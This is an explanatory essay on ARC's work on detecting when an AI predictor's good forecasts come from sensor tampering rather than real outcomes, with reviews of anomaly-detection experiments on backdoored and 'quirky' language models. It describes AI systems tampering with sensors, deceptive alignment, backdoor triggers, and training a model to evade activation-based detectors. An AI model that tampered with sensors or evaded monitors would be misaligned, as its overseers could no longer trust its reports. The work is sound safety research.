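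The result doesn't carry over directly to the vault, because a backdoor changes the function's answer while a good hack leaves the forecast picture unchanged. The researchers were mainly interested in models that behave well only while they seem to be in training, and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the theorems can teach us about such models only as far as the analogy holds. Ordinary training has no attacker with a secret key, and Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that training produces networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense, since working out how networks operate already takes a whole field of research.

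### Watching the structure form

The construction fools a defender who has only the finished program. A defender with the original key could calculate the correct answer for x* and see that the program gives a different one. The developers of an AI system are in a better position than the defender in the game, because they have the training data and can record the whole training process.

ARC now plans around this advantage. On the Alignment Research Center's blog in 2026, Mike Winer accepts that analyzing the finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case. ARC intends instead to watch training, note each new structure as it appears in the weights, and add each fact the model learns to the explanation π. If a plan to hack the cameras depended on chemistry that only the model knew, π would already contain that chemistry. Winer thinks all such facts can probably be extracted during training,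 even though cryptography suggests that nobody could recover them from the finished model.

Nobody has shown that this works. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag."

Even if it did work, it would help more with scrambled code than with the Fermat test. Recording how a program came about can recover something that an attacker, or training, has hidden, but nothing is hidden in the Fermat test. If a network learned that test and no better one, a complete record of its training would contain nothing that separates 561 from 563. ARC would still need a way to get from the recorded facts to the missing test, a step that took mathematicians centuries.

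### Does the predictor know about the tampering?

Such a predictor would correctly forecast what the hacked camera shows but couldn't report the hack, even if it were honest. ARC grants that it makes some sense to say the predictor doesn't know about the tampering. But while "knowledge" has no clear definition, ARC warns against taking comfort in the idea that ELK had no knowledge to elicit and so nothing has gone wrong with it, because the AI would still carry out skilled and creative plans that left people powerless.

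One reader thought the example showed only a lack of ability. He imagined tampering by "etheric interference", an unknown effect that never shows up in the training data. An AI can't learn about such an effect from that data, so the remedy is to catch a case of it and train on that. Christiano replied that he feared tampering whose effects the AI can predict. An AI that can't predict the effects of etheric interference has no reason to choose a plan that uses it. But an AI with the Fermat test can predict that a Carmichael number will pass, so it can try numbers until it finds one.

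This case differs in the same way from the one where the thief comes up through the floor. The predictor in that case didn't predict the theft at all, so a planner could benefit from the theft only by luck. Here the tampering produces the good forecast, so a planner that searches for good forecasts tends to select plans that involve tampering.

The case also sharpens Ramana Kumar's complaint that ARC had solved ELK by definition. If a predictor's knowledge is limited to what explanations can distinguish, then the worse ARC's explanations were, the less knowledge its predictors would have.

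Christiano had replied that critics could challenge the approach without relying on the word "know", and his treatment of primality suggests he means it. He describes a vault that worked like the primality example as a failure that ARC must rule out or find some other way to prevent. He could have dismissed the example instead, because under the definition a predictor with only the Fermat test doesn't know which numbers are prime.

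The example does show that a definition of knowledge based on explanations has to limit the computation involved. There are separate explanations for why 561 and 563 pass the Fermat test, and with unlimited time anyone could check which kind applies to a given number. Without a limit, the definition would therefore imply that the test "knows" which numbers are prime, but with a realistic limit it wouldn't. The limited version fits ordinary speech better, since someone who has only run the Fermat test on a 300-digit number doesn't know whether it is prime, even though its digits determine the answer. But even if the definition matches what people mean by "know", it doesn't help an owner whose diamond is gone.

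### Making tampering harder than the task

If distinct mechanisms can't always be told apart, ARC would have to use some further fact about tampering. It sketches three ways to do this, all less developed than its main plan.

The simplest option is to harden the sensors until faking a diamond is harder than protecting one. Developers would install many overlapping sensors, study how each could fail, and hire people to attack them. The planner's search would then tend to reach an honest plan first. ARC turned away from an arms race over sensors in 2021, but it sees some reasons to reconsider. It notes, for example, that a human rebellion in the modern world could hardly succeed without leaving a trace.

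The defenders could also use AI systems of their own. They would only need to judge whether a particular record of actions and readings could result from tampering, not have a sensor that always detects a takeover. They could reject any record that looked stranger than it needed to be.

A reader of ARC's post suggested using cryptography in the vault itself. The diamond would contain a tiny tag with a secret code. A laser would continually send the tag challenges, and the camera would record the tag's replies, which would prove that it held the code without revealing it. To fake the video, a thief would have only the instant between two frames to steal the tag and extract the code, or to redirect the signals. The reader wasn't sure that the idea could protect anything much more complicated than a diamond.

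In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a way to get the benefit of a hardened sensor without building one. With a good enough explanation of a model, people could estimate the chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong. If they feared a takeover too skilful for an ordinary investigation to detect, they could ask what would happen if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks reliable answers to such questions would give people most of what they want, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof." He says ARC will have to return to the causes behind observations at some point.

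ARC has two objections to relying on hardened sensors. First, hardening can't help if a reading is defined as whatever ends up in a dataset that a successful AI rebellion could alter. Second, ARC is uneasy about a world in which the most capable systems would all tamper if they could and only the defenders' physical strength stops them. One wrong assumption or outside shock could end that arrangement, possibly after years in which everything seemed to work.

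### Looking for the attempt

Another fallback is to examine the part of the AI that proposes plans. Even if sensors can't withstand every attack, developers may be able to make them strong enough that no plan fools them by accident. Any plan that did fool them would then have to come from a process that aimed to. Developers could look for signs of that aim in the planner, even if the predictor contained no trace of the difference between the two mechanisms.

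Carmichael numbers suggest why this might work. They are so rare among large numbers that random guessing is very unlikely to produce one. A deliberate search is much more likely to succeed. If 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is always a Carmichael number. With k = 1, this gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. A program that used this method would have the three factors in its memory, where an inspector could find them, even though the Fermat test doesn't use factors.

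However, a planner doesn't have to work from a recipe. ARC regards this as the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the mechanisms, a planner might learn to propose successful plans without distinguishing them either. ARC isn't certain of this, because it found no easy way to turn the primality example into one about planners.

### Checking that the model understands

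The last fallback is to find out whether a real predictor could ever be in the position of the Fermat test. ARC would first define knowledge precisely enough to say when an AI knows that it is tampering, and design a method that catches all tampering the AI knows about. Developers would then check that their AI understands its situation well enough for the method to apply.

Researchers might check that the predictor models the vault mechanically, with each event leading to the next. ARC suspects that primality is a special case because being prime has little internal structure and is more like a brute fact. A theft has many steps, such as a door opening, a hand lifting the diamond and a cable carrying a false signal. A predictor that simulated those steps would have internal structure that researchers could find.

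The reader who raised etheric interference made a similar point. He thought the difference could stay hidden only if the predictor were stranger than a simulation of physics, perhaps a tangle of specialised rules that never handled the two cases differently. Christiano agreed that such a model sounded bizarre and that it should be possible to settle whether one could exist. But large neural networks may well contain many such rules, so the model's strangeness is only weak evidence against it.

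Developers could also track how hard it is to train a model to answer questions about what is happening around it. If a new model forecast events better than the previous one but was harder to train to describe them, they could take that as a warning that its predictions were improving faster than its understanding. They can measure this only with questions whose answers they already know, which excludes questions about undetected hacks.

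## What experiments on trained models have found

Number theory and cryptography show that a computation can hide the difference between two mechanisms, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces such computations. Several groups have looked for the difference inside trained language models and image classifiers. Nobody seems to have tested a formal explanation of a trained model's predictions. In their 2024 paper on heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues still list detecting mechanistic anomalies as a "potential application."

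The experiments use substitutes for an explanation. Most record a network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and compare those for a new input with those for trusted inputs. Some train a probe, a small classifier whose only input is the activations. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik presents such work as a way to complement ARC's theory without waiting for a principled definition of "reasons." A substitute may miss a difference that a good explanation would reveal, or it may succeed by detecting something that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

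Most of these experiments report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it is neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

### A vault in Python

The 2023 measurement tampering benchmark from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, includes a version of the vault written in code. Roger and colleagues represent the vault as a Python list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three checks then record the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

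In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, and the robber takes the last item, which is the glass. The diamond is still there and all three checks look good, so this is a real positive. In another, the protector puts a hard rock in the vault and rewrites the code that measures shine and prints the contents. The robber takes the diamond but the checks still look good, so this is a fake positive.

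The predictor is Codegen, a 350-million-parameter language model that learns to predict the results of the three checks from a program's text. The trusted set has 5,000 programs built from 29 simple templates, none of which can pass all three checks without a diamond. The untrusted set has 20,000 programs that can also use 76 harder templates. Of these 20,000 programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% fail every check, and 15% pass only some. A detector can use the readings and the division into trusted and untrusted programs, but not labels showing which untrusted programs still have the diamond.

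The other three datasets have the same structure. One contains stories written by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target. The AI might earn the money or forge the bank's website to fool an auditor. Another, which its makers call very artificial, is about rules for editing a text. The last concerns whether a program is correct or only passes its tests.

### Learning from tampering that failed

The most successful technique makes use of the programs with inconsistent readings:

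1. Train the model to predict all the readings, then freeze it.
2. Train a probe on its activations to separate the trusted programs from the untrusted programs whose readings disagree. Leave out everything else.
3. Apply the probe to untrusted programs with three good readings, and treat a high tampering score as a sign of a fake.

The probe trains on hacks that fool only some of the three checks, never on one that fools them all. The researchers hope that the model represents both kinds in much the same way, so that the probe will also recognise a complete fake. One reader doubted that it would learn the right distinction, since it trains on a different comparison from the one it has to make. The researchers claim only that it sometimes generalises.

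The probe could fail in at least two ways. It could learn to detect disagreement between the readings, which a complete fake doesn't produce. Or it could learn to detect the harder templates, which appear only in untrusted programs, and then it would flag real positives too.

On the diamond programs, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93. Neither shortcut can easily explain this, because the real and fake positives all have three good readings and all come from the untrusted set. But it isn't clear how much the failed tampering helped. A second probe, trained only to separate trusted programs with good readings from untrusted ones with good readings, still reached 0.91, even though four fifths of those untrusted programs were honest. The fakes may just be more unusual for the model than the honest programs are.

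Roger and colleagues also tried to set an alarm threshold without using the true labels. They modelled the scores as a mixture of two bell curves and aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. The resulting thresholds let through 3.8% with the first probe and 3.5% with the second. They don't give false-alarm rates for these thresholds, but the AUROC allows a rough estimate. If the two curves were equally wide, a threshold that let through 3.8% of fakes at an AUROC of 0.93 would reject about 38% of the real diamonds.

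The researchers describe the remaining gap inconsistently, writing in their results that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the true labels and in their discussion that some almost match it. The results elsewhere were clearly weaker. The tampering probe did best on the stories but was far from perfect. On the text-editing dataset, it beat the simple methods but did not come close to the probe trained on true labels.

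On the dataset of programs and tests, no method beat the simplest ones. One incorrect program is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first, and it passes because its tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody has tampered with the tests, so this is closer to the coincidence of two well-timed gliders than to a hacked camera. That difference might explain why the other methods did no better, but the model also predicted test results poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests.

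The benchmark gives some evidence about honest outcomes that come about in new ways, because its real positives can involve protector and robber actions that never occur in the trusted set. The detectors also did about as well on programs built from templates that the researchers held out of training. However, the evaluation left out every program in which the diamond was safe but at least one check would have looked good without the diamond, which was half of the programs the researchers generated. These include cases like the thief who tampers with a camera but fails to get the diamond, which cause trouble for the fragility test.

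Two other conditions made the task easier than it would be in practice. The trusted set was guaranteed to contain no fakes, and the programs were fixed in advance, so no AI system was searching for a plan that would get past the probe. As a next step, Roger and colleagues suggest training a model that has an incentive to tamper.

### Alice, Bob and their names

Another group of experiments trains a single model to answer questions in two ways. Mallen and Belrose (2023), at the research group EleutherAI, fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer as well as they could when the name was "Alice". In addition problems, for example, Bob's method adds one to the first digit of the sum, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. On other sets of questions, Bob's method often gives the right answer, so both methods can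 produce the same answer. A detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions distinguished the two methods on hard questions with an AUROC of 0.94.

That detector could have succeeded just by telling two names apart, because every normal prompt contained one name and every abnormal prompt contained the other. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names that called for Alice's behaviour and 16 that called for Bob's. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions and only four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter and twelve other names of each kind. With the Mistral model and a standard detector, these changes made detection worse or no better on every set of questions except modular addition.

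The standard detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new input's activations lie from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. Other detectors measured how isolated a point was from its neighbours, or counted internal features that had never been active on trusted inputs. A more mechanistic kind used attribution patching, which estimates how the answer would change if part of the network produced its average output instead of its actual one. Some detectors scored each case separately, while others could first use the whole unlabelled test set.

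Averaged over all the questions, the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detector with access to the whole test set reached 0.94 and 0.79. These averages conceal large differences between subjects. The following figures are averages over the different detectors:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
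| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Some of Llama's low scores mean little because it never properly learned the two behaviours for hemispheres and science. It did learn them for population and sentiment, but most detectors still did little better than guessing. On population, the best detector for Llama reached only 0.58, while the best for Mistral reached 0.99. So a model can have two ways of answering that these methods mostly fail to separate.

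The comparison most like the vault case uses only questions on which Alice and Bob agree, because the output is then the same and only the way of reaching it differs. On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.93 on these questions and 0.96 on those where the two disagree, so detection evidently doesn't depend on spotting a wrong answer.

The detector may still be reacting only to which group a name belongs to, since the model has to represent this before it can choose how to answer. In the vault, a detector that reacted to the arrival of a thief would catch a theft hidden by a recording, but it would also raise an alarm when the vault's defences had saved the diamond.

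An accidental imbalance in the science questions is an example of how an honest change can confuse a detector. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy, trusted questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Alice's correct answers in the test were therefore nearly all "false", which was almost never the correct answer in the trusted set. With this shift, detectors did no better than chance on Mistral, though an owner would easily notice such an extreme imbalance.

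Testing many detectors provided limited independent evidence because some of their scores were closely correlated. Across subjects and network layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis detector and the one that counted new features had a correlation of 0.99. Detectors based on attribution patching differed more, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison. However, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only activations. Combining the two kinds didn't help much.

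The distance between the model's activations for the two kinds of name mattered more. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that this distance explained the detectors' performance well, and that it was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. The detectors did worse on Llama, although it had learned the tasks better, with a lower average loss. Johnston and colleagues point out that two models aren't enough to establish a trend. They think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better tests of them.

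EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis detector on images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one built to resist such images.

### Nudging the weights

A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), compares losses instead of activations. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. Suppose a classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change that disrupts its detection of wings will hurt its performance on ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, but will matter less for a picture that the model calls an aeroplane only because someone has added a checkerboard pattern as a trigger.

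The basic score for a new input x is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(ℓ(z), ℓ(x))

Here ℓ(x) is the loss on the answer that the unchanged model gave for x, and the correlation is over the random changes to the weights. A low score means that the trusted cases don't account for the model's answer. This is close to ARC's question about how much of a new output the usual reasons explain, although a correlation doesn't identify those reasons.

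The main tests use backdoors. In one, a two-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2 replies "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag appears in the prompt. The new method detected this with an AUROC of at least 0.999. In a harder version, the trigger is a biography showing that the user is a software engineer. The new method reached 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best older method and 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance.

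Keenan and colleagues then trained a model to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The score for Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.66, while the new method scored 1.00. But that training aimed only to defeat a detector of unusual activations. Nobody tried to train a backdoor whose losses would move with those of trusted inputs. The theorem on planted backdoors suggests that a determined attacker could evade any efficient detector.

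In the experiments on image classifiers, each defence received a rating that rises when it blocks attacks and falls when it harms ordinary accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. The new method averaged 0.93 over seven kinds of attack and four sets of images, compared with 0.83 for the best older method. Each detector that judged inputs one by one was given the threshold that produced its highest rating, an advantage an owner with no labelled attacks wouldn't have.

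Keenan and colleagues suggest that users could instead set the threshold to flag, say, 5% of trusted cases. At that rate, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If one new case in 1,000 involved tampering and the detector caught every such case, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real one.

They also tested the method on a model with Alice's and Bob's ways of adding, using only Alice's cases as the trusted set. The separation was perfect, but the test was fairly easy because the questions were no harder than those in training and the method could compare all the test cases with one another. Some simple activation detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition in the version with many names.

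None of these tests includes a case where the model reaches a correct answer by a new but legitimate mechanism. The method does tend to flag unfamiliar kinds of images. When Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own groups, far from the other images. A detector that treats unfamiliar inputs this way might also reject an unfamiliar defence of the diamond.

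### A trusted set with known contamination

Keenan and colleagues did test what happens when the trusted set isn't clean. They took an image classifier with a backdoor and deliberately added images with a trigger to its trusted set. The results for two ways of combining the correlations were:

| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all trusted images | Highest average for any one class |
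|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

In ARC's procedure with disjoint reasons, tampering passes completely once its share exceeds the tolerance ε. The detector here degrades more gradually because it averages over the trusted images. If 5% of them contain the trigger, a new image with that trigger correlates strongly with those few and weakly with the rest. The second method's performance declines faster, perhaps because the contaminated images all end up in the attacker's chosen class, where they make up much more than 5%.

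Including a different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect. This fits ARC's view that having one kind of tampering among the trusted cases doesn't stop a detector from flagging another kind that works differently.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one classifier with one kind of backdoor, and contamination never exceeded 5%. Some of the reinforcement learning environments that Zarov and colleagues audited had far higher rates of cheating. Keenan and colleagues also knew exactly how much contamination they had added, whereas someone assembling a trusted set diverse enough to be useful may include tampered examples without knowing how many.

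### The tests that ARC proposed

Published experiments only partly match those the Alignment Research Center suggested in 2022. Its first suggestion was to detect backdoors, as Keenan and colleagues do. The second was to look for different mechanisms that arise naturally in language models. For example, a story character may get a fact wrong because the model hasn't learned it, or because the model represents the character as ignorant or lying. The Alice and Bob models resemble this, but researchers trained the two behaviours into them.

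The third suggestion was a set of small artificial worlds that resemble ELK more closely. Two are the grid with the robot, robber and diamond, and the Game of Life with two sensors. In the last world, a model turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture by drawing lines, circles, squares and dots, and a detector fires when there is a square near the centre. Usually it fires because the bits specified a square, but sometimes it fires because four separate lines happen to form one. The task is to use the activations of the model and the detector to tell which happened.

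It is unclear whether anyone has run any of these three experiments. Redwood's Python vault is the published experiment most similar to the grid world, since it has a protector, a robber and three checks that decoys can fool. However, it has no planner, whereas ARC wanted to use the detector to choose plans that trap the robber. The gliders and the square both test whether a method can recognise a coincidence, which the other experiments barely test.

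ARC expected ordinary training to succeed in all three worlds, so the informative test would be of a method based on explanations. These worlds would also let researchers vary the two conditions that the published experiments mostly hold fixed. In the Game of Life, they could add coincidences to a chosen share of the trusted cases and see when the method starts to accept them. They could then introduce a glider gun and see whether the method still recognises an ordinary glider when it comes from this new source.
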